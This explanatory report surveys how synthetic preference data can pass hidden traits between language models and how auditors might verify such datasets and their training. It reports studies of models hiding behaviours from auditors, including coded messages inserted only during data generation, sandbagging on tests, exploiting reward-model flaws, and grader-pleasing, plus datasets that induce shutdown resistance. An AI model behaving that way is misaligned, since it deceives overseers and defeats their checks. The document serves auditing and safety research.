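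None of these studies tried to recover a constitution that an AI judge had used. The artificial datasets of Findeis and colleagues come closest, with 30 pairs and three rules that never conflicted. A better test would have a judge label several thousand pairs under a realistic constitution, then ask researchers who hadn't seen the constitution to recover it from the labeled pairs. Until someone runs this test, auditors can use these methods to find what a synthetic dataset rewards, but they won't know how often they would be wrong to conclude that its judge followed the stated constitution.

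## Traits that pass between models without showing in the data

An auditor who recovers principles from preference labels relies on visible differences in the answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of it. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers began to name owls as its favourite animal.

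### The number experiments

Researchers call the model that writes the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. The teacher's preference for owls came from its system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request. The requests were only for more numbers. In a typical example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the request lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A filter discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. The student started as a copy of the same model, was not given the system prompt and trained only on the sequences that passed the filter.

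These students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Cloud and colleagues got similar effects through computer code and written mathematical reasoning. They also fine-tuned some teachers to misbehave broadly. Those teachers passed on the misbehaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

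Favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and more complex ones need further study, according to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a skill. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer ordinary instructions and filtered out anything related to spelling or counting letters. A student that started from the same original model got better at counting letters after training on about 11,000 of the remaining answers.

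### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Suppose training has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any inputs, however unrelated to the trait, the teacher's outputs now differ from the starting model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is

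$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher, and it points partly towards the teacher whenever the shift changes the outputs. This holds whether the inputs are numbers, code or noise. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so its step could point either way.

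The argument covers only a small step near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps keep the same direction (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*, 2026). An experiment with image classifiers suggests that they can. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, while the student sees only random noise and copies a separate set of the teacher's outputs that played no part in the digit training (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) confirms that the student acquires the teacher's trait in this way over many steps.

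Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different origins. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) searched more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and found some. They trained thousands of small student models on number sequences and compared each with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
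|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

In the third row, the share of students above every control would rarely exceed about 2% by chance, so the effect is real but usually tiny. Most of this data came from different Pythia models, and the strongest transfers between them often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared starting model, but having one makes a large difference. A teacher and student can easily share a starting model, because developers often use one version of a model to help train the next. In the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, they do so by design.

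### Paraphrases that keep the original meaning

Most preference data is prose, which contains more for a filter to check than numbers do. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait could pass through paraphrases, which had to preserve the meaning of the original sentences. They used a system prompt to tell a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects several times each. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words related to the animal. They then trained a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt.

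The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and the preference for eagles by 11.1. Elephants and wolves gained between two and three points, and the 3.6-point rise for owls could have been due to chance.

The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase negative sentences about dolphins, including one that called them "vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures". Training on these paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points, and the equivalent test with eagles produced a 12.8-point increase. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect. The dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed the criticism in about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases that the researchers checked, which is probably too few to explain the result.

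Models also rewrite text in preference data pipelines, as in CuratorKIT and some watermarking methods. If these results also hold for rewriting, even an accurate rewrite could introduce a trait of the rewriting model, so the generation record should identify that model and include its full instructions.

### Hidden signals in preference labels

A judge only chooses between answers, so it has much less room than a generator to pass on a trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choices alone could pass one on, using two copies of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B, one as a neutral student and one as the judge.

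The student generated five continuations of each number sequence. The judge calculated the probability of each continuation twice, once with a system prompt about loving cats, lions or pandas and once with a neutral prompt. The continuation whose probability rose most under the animal prompt became the preferred answer, and the one whose probability rose least became the rejected answer. The researchers trained the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO. They trained a second copy on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a control on pairs chosen with the neutral prompt alone.

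Finally, they asked each model to choose its favourite of five animals, using 50 versions of the question. The table shows how often one model gave the target animal a higher probability than another did. If the labels had no effect, the figures should be near 50%.

| Target animal | Original labels against control | Reversed labels against control | Original against reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
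| Cat | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% | 52% |

For cats and lions, the labels changed the student's preference, and reversing them changed it in the opposite direction. There was little sign of transfer for pandas. In a second round, the trained students wrote new answers for the judge. This widened the gap between original and reversed labels for all three animals when the researchers trained on single answers without DPO, but narrowed it when they used DPO.

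In a more realistic test, the judge read two continuations and named the one that better matched its "inner preferences", then did so again with the order reversed. This avoided comparing the judge's own probabilities under two system prompts, which ordinary judges do not do. The model trained on the original labels now beat the one trained on reversed labels on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, the opposite of what the researchers expected. When the judge had acquired its preference through training and also had the animal prompt, the figures were higher for lions (84%) and pandas (62%) but only 2% for cats.

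This is weak evidence that an ordinary judge passes on its own hidden preferences. It does not show that such labels are harmless, because 0% is as far from chance as 100%. The cat labels may have affected the student in an unpredicted way, although chance differences between training runs could also explain the result.

Choosing which preference pairs to keep can also pass on a trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started with 740,000 existing pairs and used a small model to select the 25,000 whose labels best matched an instruction to flatter the user. Five models trained on the selection all became more sycophantic than models trained on random pairs, and four of the five were unrelated to the model that made the selection. An auditor with only the 25,000 pairs would find existing answers with their original labels and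 could easily miss the selecting model's role, which the discarded pairs and the filter's instructions would reveal.

### Whether the effect survives ordinary training

Many of these experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank determines how many independent changes it can make to each part of the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

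Transfer also depended on the system prompt. At one LoRA rank, a student trained with Qwen's default prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt and 12.9% when tested with none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. If Nief and colleagues are right, a large developer that trains every weight and serves customers with many different system prompts would face little risk. The risk would fall mainly on smaller developers who use LoRA to save money.

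Feng and colleagues replied in November 2026 that much of this pattern came from using one learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step, for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. But with 500,000 different sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective.

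Two other studies found transfer without LoRA. Tang and colleagues observed it in a small language model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully trained students generated pictures of cats more often than the original model did. LoRA alone therefore does not explain the effect, but full training seems to need far more data to produce it. Half a million sequences is more than 12 times the 40,000 pairs in the example dataset, but a large developer could easily obtain that many. Real datasets also mix sources, and Hu and colleagues found that transfer weakened as they replaced a biased teacher's numbers with unrelated ones.

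When Feng and colleagues trained models on preference pairs selected to pass on a love of owls, a higher $\beta$ in DPO made the transfer stronger. This matters because a developer might raise $\beta$, which holds the model closer to its starting point, to prevent unwanted changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that limits on training favour simple changes, and that a general liking for owls is one of the simplest that fit the data.

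*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers a related explanation. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes its behaviour a particular way. The researchers measured the average change that a system prompt about cats made to the teacher's internal activity, and found that training changed the student's activity in a similar way. Removing the direction of this change from the teacher while it wrote the training numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the change in the trained student removed more than half of the acquired preference.

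This would explain why filters fail and why the starting model matters. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also changes the teacher's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. A filter removes the references to cats but leaves those number choices, which a copy of the model can best reproduce by learning the same vector. Among 16 animals, the more a vector changed the original model's stated preference, the better the preference for that animal tended to transfer, and preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer.

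In large-scale training, a broad tendency such as flattery or excessive caution may therefore pass between models more easily than a detailed rule with exceptions, although Blank and colleagues did not test this for full constitutions. They also concluded that subliminal learning needs LoRA and a particular class of training algorithm, but the later experiments contradict this.

Results vary across model families, but a dataset that seems harmless in one training run can pass on a trait in another. Hu and colleagues saw almost no transfer in two Llama 3 models with the usual method. When they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during both training and testing, transfer occurred with the same data. None of these experiments covers the full training of a frontier model, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

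### Searching the data for the cause

People and language models cannot identify the teacher's favourite animal by reading the number sequences, but the sequences still contain statistical evidence of it. SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, searches for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to produce the data. It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with seven for the best earlier method. It also found signs of flattery in the selected preference pairs with some models, but returned generic or irrelevant prompts with others. It was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt.

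SALVE needs access to a model's weights, and in the number experiments it used the same model that had written the data. An auditor using it this way therefore has to know which model wrote the data.

Data attribution traces a behaviour back to the training items that may have caused it. Each item shifts a model's weights in some direction during training. The usual methods compare that shift with the one that would make the behaviour more likely, and score an item higher the closer the match. Because the scores don't depend on what an item appears to be about, attribution might identify items that pass on a trait even when people can't detect the trait by reading them.

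In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open-weight models with three animals each. The simplest method, GradCos, measured how closely the two pushes aligned. A variant subtracted the average score for 16 other animals. EK-FAC, which takes more compute, also adjusted for how sensitive the model was to changes in each direction. They ranked the number sequences and the individual tokens by score, then trained new students on different parts of the ranking.

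EK-FAC worked well for a preference for dogs in Qwen 2.5 3B. The 30% of sequences it scored highest had the full effect, as did the top 10% of tokens. Its scores were much less informative for a preference for elephants in the same model. Ranking whole sequences worked poorly in a small Llama model and hardly at all in OLMo 3 7B, except for dogs. Ranking tokens with EK-FAC was somewhat useful in every case, while the two simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

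The most effective approach overall was to find the tokens where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. This requires those other teachers, which an outside auditor is unlikely to have. A developer that had kept the generator could create them, but only after guessing which trait to investigate. Attribution likewise requires the auditor to specify a behaviour before scoring anything, and in this test it also required a model that already had the trait. Even then, removing the highest-scoring items would not reliably remove the trait.

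### Testing the generator as well as the data

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Knowing how the model that generated the data behaves can therefore reveal a risk that the data does not. Suppose one developer has 10,000 paraphrases from the dolphin-loving teacher and another has 10,000 from the neutral one. Both sets pass the same checks for accuracy and keywords, but students trained on them behave differently. Asking each teacher for its favourite animal would show which set carries the risk. Gisler and colleagues likewise suggest that tracking provenance and testing the generator may work where filtering fails.

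Provenance is therefore safety evidence as well as good bookkeeping. Model G wrote all the answers in the example dataset, so a developer worried about flattery should test Model G in open conversation, even if its answers to risky requests seem neutral. The test should use the exact release and full system prompt from the generation record. In many of these experiments the trait came entirely from the prompt, so the same model would have passed a test without that prompt. Any model that judged, rewrote or filtered the data needs testing too, though the evidence for transfer through an ordinary judge's labels is weaker.

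The record should also state which base model each of these models came from. The example datasheet gives Model G's release date but not its base. If the new model shares that base, an unwanted trait in Model G is a greater concern.

A good test result is less informative than a bad one, because evaluators can only test for traits they think of. The strength of a trait in the teacher also only imperfectly predicts how much of it will transfer. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that gave them a preference for bears, then trained students on the teachers' word probabilities. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about equally biased but greatly reduced transfer. Writing the statements in the first person made the teachers more biased but reduced transfer.

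## How to audit a synthetic preference dataset

An audit of a synthetic preference dataset should establish whether the developer's account of the data is true and how the data affects a model trained on it. The cheapest checks come first, because a bad result early can make later checks pointless. For example, if the counts in the generation record don't add up, there is little reason to pay for a training experiment.

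| Step | Access the auditor needs | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconcile the counts | Generation record, final file, discarded pairs and an independent log of model calls | The record is complete |
| 2. Re-run the generator and judge | Exact model releases, prompts, settings and seeds | The named models could have produced this data |
| 3. Compare the labels with the constitution | Pairs, constitution and people to read a sample | The labels mostly follow the stated rules |
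| 4. Test the generator and judge | Permission to query both models with their full prompts | Neither model shows the traits the auditor tested for |
| 5. Train a small model with and without the data | Whole dataset, a starting model and computing power | The data did not change the tested behaviours in that model |

### Counting and sampling

A script can confirm that the example dataset's record accounts for all 50,000 original pairs, including the 10,000 discarded ones, and that every final label matches the stored votes. The auditor then compares the record with the gateway's log. If the log contains 130,000 judgements instead of the expected 100,000, the developer may have rerun the judge on some pairs and chosen which verdicts to keep.

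Other checks need a person, who can read only a sample. The developer should give the auditor a hash of the final file before the auditor draws the sample, so that nobody can clean up the chosen pairs. If a share $f$ of the pairs is faulty, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen pairs include no faults is about

$$(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the pairs in a dataset are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing no faulty pairs. An auditor who finds no faults in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. In a dataset of 40,000 pairs, that still allows for nearly 400 faulty ones.

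The same sample is poor at finding rare faults. If someone had altered 40 pairs, or 0.1%, the auditor would miss all of them about 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to read about 2,900 pairs. At two minutes per pair, that would take 97 hours instead of 10.

Sampling from the pairs where a fault would matter most can help. A refusal was the preferred response in 5,800 of the 40,000 pairs. If all 40 altered pairs were among them, a random sample of 300 from that group would miss them all about 12% of the time. The auditor would learn nothing about the other 34,200 pairs, so this sample should supplement the general one.

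These calculations assume a reader recognises a fault on sight. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) taught a model traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality by altering the training data for 5% of prompts, both in the preference pairs and in an earlier stage of training. In the example, 5% would be 2,000 pairs, and a sample of 300 would contain about 15. The auditor would almost certainly read some of these, but might see only a confident answer preferred to a neutral one.

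### Telling chance from tampering in a re-run

If an auditor reruns a judge and gets a different verdict from the recorded one, the record may still be accurate, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same case. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports that verdicts flipped between repeated trials 13.3% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0. These rates vary too much for an auditor to rely on a published one, so the auditor has to measure the judge's consistency on the dataset itself.

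The auditor runs the judge twice more on the same sample, using the original prompt and settings and showing the answers in both orders each time. The dataset contains only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, so the auditor should set aside any pair on which either new run gives conflicting verdicts. For the remaining pairs, the same process should have produced the stored label and the two new labels, so any two of them should disagree about equally often.

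Suppose 900 of 1,000 sampled pairs remain and the two new runs disagree on 27 of them, or 3%. If the stored labels also disagree with the first new run on about 3%, the record passes. If they disagree on 90 pairs, or 10%, chance is a poor explanation. When the judge disagrees with itself at rate $d$ and someone has reversed a random share $f$ of the labels, the expected mismatch rate is

$$m = d + f(1-2d)$$

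With $d$ at 3% and $m$ at 10%, $f$ is about 7%. A different judge or an edited prompt could produce the same gap, so the auditor would still have to find the cause.

This comparison can't reveal a few altered labels. At a mismatch rate of 3%, chance alone would produce about 1,200 mismatches across the full dataset, and 40 reversed labels wouldn't stand out among them. More votes on the mismatched pairs would help, because the judge's votes will split on a close pair, while nearly all the new votes will go against the stored label on a clear-cut pair with a reversed label. Banerjee and colleagues paid about one cent for two answers and 32 votes, so at that price all 40,000 pairs would cost around $400. A larger judge would cost more, but auditors can often afford to re-run the judge on every pair and use sampling only for human review.

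Checking the generator is harder, because at ordinary temperatures it writes a different answer each time. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test for auditors who have the model's weights, settings and random seed. The auditor recalculates each token choice, scores how far the stored token departs from the result, and checks whether rounding errors could explain the differences. A substituted model or a changed temperature should produce larger differences. If the developer's software gives exactly repeatable outputs, the auditor only has to regenerate the text and check that it is identical to the stored version. According to *EigenAI* (2026), repeatable outputs require fixing the exact versions of the GPU software and drivers, so the generation record should include them.

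Both methods fail if the developer has overwritten the March release of Model G. If another company has retired Model J, auditors can compare the model's saved replies to test questions with those of a proposed substitute, but they can't use the saved replies to verify the labels.

### When the auditor's model shares the judge's biases

A successful re-run shows that the judge is consistent, not that it followed the constitution. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined AI judges that scored essays and found that each was consistently too harsh or too lenient in its own way. Changing the temperature barely affected this bias, and repeating the scoring made the estimates more precise without correcting it.

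Step 3 therefore needs people and a model other than the judge, although that model may share the judge's biases. If Model J wrongly chose the longer answer in 2,000 pairs and the auditor's model also favours long answers, the auditor's model would give the same wrong labels, and this shared mistake would raise reconstruction accuracy.

An auditor who uses a model to check preference labels can measure how often the model misses a particular kind of error by planting examples of it. People first agree on 100 pairs in which the constitution clearly favours the shorter answer. The auditor then reverses half of the labels and asks the model to find the errors. If the model finds only 30 of the 50, the auditor should assume that the model misses about 40% of similar errors in the dataset.

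Human checks also give a direct estimate of how many labels people would dispute. In the example, employees agreed with 430 of the 500 labels they checked. If those 500 were a random sample, employees would probably dispute between 4,400 and 6,800 of all 40,000 labels. The auditor should read the 70 disagreements to see whether many involve the same subject, such as medication doses, or the same pattern, such as choosing the longer answer.

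### Testing the generator under working conditions

Subliminal learning is one reason to test the models that produced a dataset as well as its text. The tests should include the conditions under which the models produced it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to insert coded messages about AI welfare, but only when the model believes it is generating synthetic data. An auditor who tested such a model only in ordinary conversation would miss this behaviour.

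Even good tests miss a lot. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator ordinary chat access to each model and ten guesses, and it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Across all tools, the success rate averaged only 22.2% for the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and then been strongly trained not to confess.

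Some of these models may have been hard to catch because they seldom misbehaved. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's smaller versions using criteria set in advance, and only seven passed. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the original model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. The main AuditBench results come from a larger model, so this screening doesn't directly explain the low success rates.

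### Training with and without the data

The last step tests the data's effect directly. The auditor trains one copy of a model on the developer's full mixture and another on the same mixture with this dataset replaced by an equal number of pairs from other sources. The replacement keeps the training the same length, because shorter training could change behaviour by itself. A third copy, trained with the 4,000 discarded pairs put back, would show whether the quality filter made the model refuse less.

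Before training, the auditor should choose which behaviours to test and how large a difference matters, as in the AuditBench screening. Each run should also be repeated with several random seeds. Otherwise a difference between two models could come from chance, or from testing 50 behaviours and reporting only the one that changed.

Reading the data is a poor substitute for this experiment. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. They found 6,575, most with about 150 examples, that produced behaviours such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. Machine-learning researchers then read 64 of the datasets and chose the effect of each from a list of eight. They chose a behaviour that the dataset caused 63% of the time.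 Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours.

A frontier model scored 86% on the same task, but it named the dataset's intended behaviour only 57% of the time. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets happened to cause. An auditor should therefore use a model's predictions to decide what to test. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports a worse result for data that passes on traits subliminally, where neither frontier models nor people could reliably spot such risks.

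Analysing the pairs can also suggest behaviours to test. Bhalla and colleagues looked for concepts that distinguished preferred from rejected answers in Dolci, the open preference data for Olmo 3. They found that training on Dolci made a model easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safety training.

A small test model may not behave like the one the developer sells, but the evidence is fairly encouraging for ordinary effects. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changing the training data usually affected the predictions of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters in similar ways, although the smaller models used 1/175 as much computing power. Of the datasets Ye and colleagues found using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 82% also affected one with 14 billion.

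Small models are less reliable for finding effects that are hard to predict, which are the ones an auditor most needs them to find. Ye and colleagues tried datasets on five other models. Of the datasets whose effects AI auditors had predicted correctly, 84% affected all five models, compared with only 53% of those that every AI auditor got wrong. Some effects also disappeared when the researchers trained the same model again. These datasets contained example answers instead of preference pairs, so the percentages may differ for DPO. The best choice is the developer's own starting model, or a smaller relative of it, if the auditor can get one, because subliminal effects are much stronger between models with a shared origin.

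Developers can make the same comparison at full scale, though less cleanly. Ye and colleagues recount that a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model. Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports better honesty but weaker resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that a model reads while working). The omitted training also covered hostile agents, which may explain the weaker resistance, but Anthropic changed other things between the two models.

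### Proving that the model learned from this dataset

A dishonest developer could pass all five steps with a clean dataset that it never trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the solution a proof-of-training-data, a procedure for convincing an auditor that particular data produced a particular set of weights. In the paper's version, the developer must hand over the data, the training code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The auditor then applies three checks.

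The first ties the order of training to the dataset. The developer calculates the random seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1), H(d_2), \ldots, H(d_n), r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, each $d$ is a training item and $r$ is a random number chosen by the developer. The seed determines the order in which the model is trained on the items. Reversing one label in the example dataset would change the seed, and with it the order of all 40,000 pairs. This makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

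Next, the auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data that supposedly came just before it. A model briefly fits recent training items better than older ones. Choi and colleagues measure this as

$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on held-out items} - \text{loss on } d$$

where $W$ is a checkpoint and loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For honest records, $M$ tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$. Made-up checkpoints lack this peak. Finally, the auditor repeats a few stretches of training and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones.

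The first two checks added only 1.3% to the compute used for training when the auditor sampled 1% of the data, but repeating stretches of training takes additional compute. In tests on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, the method detected several kinds of forgery, including records that joined two training runs. It can miss a modest amount of undeclared data added in a few places, which could be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

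Choi and colleagues tested their method on pretraining, so someone would have to adapt the loss measure to preference pairs and test it again. DPO on a fixed dataset meets one requirement, that the data exist before training starts. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model writes new answers as it learns. It also needs at least two checkpoints per pass through the data, so even an honest developer could not provide this proof later if it had kept only the final weights.

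The procedure also exposes the developer's data and weights to the auditor. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a scheme with the same drawback. A trusted outsider repeats the training while correcting for rounding differences between graphics chips, which requires extra storage and slower, more precise arithmetic.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this exposure by letting a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, but they are slow to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, proving one pass through the example's 40,000 pairs in batches of 128, or 313 steps, would take about 78 hours. A language model would take far longer with the same method.

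Newer systems save work by proving only LoRA fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the whole fine-tuning calculation for models with billions of parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also ties the result to a dataset that the developer committed to in advance, a link that an auditor of preference data needs.

Liang and colleagues report much faster proofs, which take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times cover only the main operations. More importantly, the proofs show how a finished model performs on the auditor's test, but not which data it was trained on. They could help confirm that a secret model refuses dangerous requests, but they could not connect it to the 40,000 pairs.

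*Training Witnesses* (2026) uses a less demanding method that checks a random sample of the training calculations and keeps a compact summary of the data. It can also provide evidence that a developer did not use particular data, which earlier statistical methods usually could not. The paper describes earlier cryptographic proofs as limited to tiny or simple networks, and the main proposal based on dedicated hardware as a formal sketch. None of these methods has yet covered the full training of a frontier model.

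### What blind tests say about auditors

In a blind auditing experiment, researchers give a model a hidden trait and ask people who haven't been told what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025, using a model trained to exploit flaws in the reward model that scored its answers. Three of the four teams discovered this objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much the data helped apart from the weights.

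AuditBench suggests that access to the training data can help an auditor. One of its models gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The AI investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data was full of them. With that tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor with the training conversations could have read those statements directly. Access would help less with a trait that leaves no visible trace in the data, as the researchers' 63% score in the study by Ye and colleagues suggests.

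More access doesn't guarantee a successful audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a team at the UK AI Security Institute that had to find which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. After 160 person-hours with access to the models and their internal activity, the team classified only one correctly. It wrongly flagged all three models that weren't underperforming and missed one of the two that were. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly.

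Further training exposed the underperforming models, because even one correct worked example restored their full ability. It also improved some models that had not been underperforming, so they looked as if they had been. The same mistake could happen in step 5, because almost any dataset will change a model somehow. The replacement dataset shows how much change is normal. The team never saw the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether access to it would have helped.

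### Internal teams, hired auditors and regulators

| | Internal team | Hired auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly everything, including unreleased models | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Independence | Low | Moderate, since the developer usually pays | High |
| Main weakness | Shares the developer's assumptions and tools | May accept gaps to keep a client | May lack staff, hardware or a legal reason to ask |
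| Best use | All five steps on every dataset | Fresh samples, re-runs and a second training test | Demanding records and checking disputed claims |

An internal team can work at a scale outsiders seldom match. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and researchers read some of the results. In roughly one episode in every 1,000, they found Opus 4.8 guessing at what would please a grader, even where that strayed from the purpose of the task. At that rate, a person reading 300 transcripts would have about a three-in-four chance of missing every case.

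This review covered how the model behaved in training, but its method would also suit a preference dataset. Its weakness is that one Claude model screened another, so the two could share a blind spot. A hired auditor could use another company's model and plant known faults to measure what each reviewer misses. The auditor should also choose the samples and have the right to publish a failed step, because a developer that controls both can pick favorable samples and withhold failures.

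Developers usually refuse outsiders this access for reasons of confidentiality. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the data and weights never leave it. Cryptography could eventually allow narrower questions. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights and later proves that its answers to an auditor's questions about them are correct. An auditor could learn the share of pairs in which a refusal was the preferred response, without seeing any of the pairs.

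A regulator needs to negotiate less, but it can demand records only for purposes the law allows. It would also need hardware similar to the developer's to repeat any training. For most datasets, a regulator would do better to require the developer to keep its checkpoints and discarded pairs, then send a qualified auditor when the public and confidential accounts disagree.
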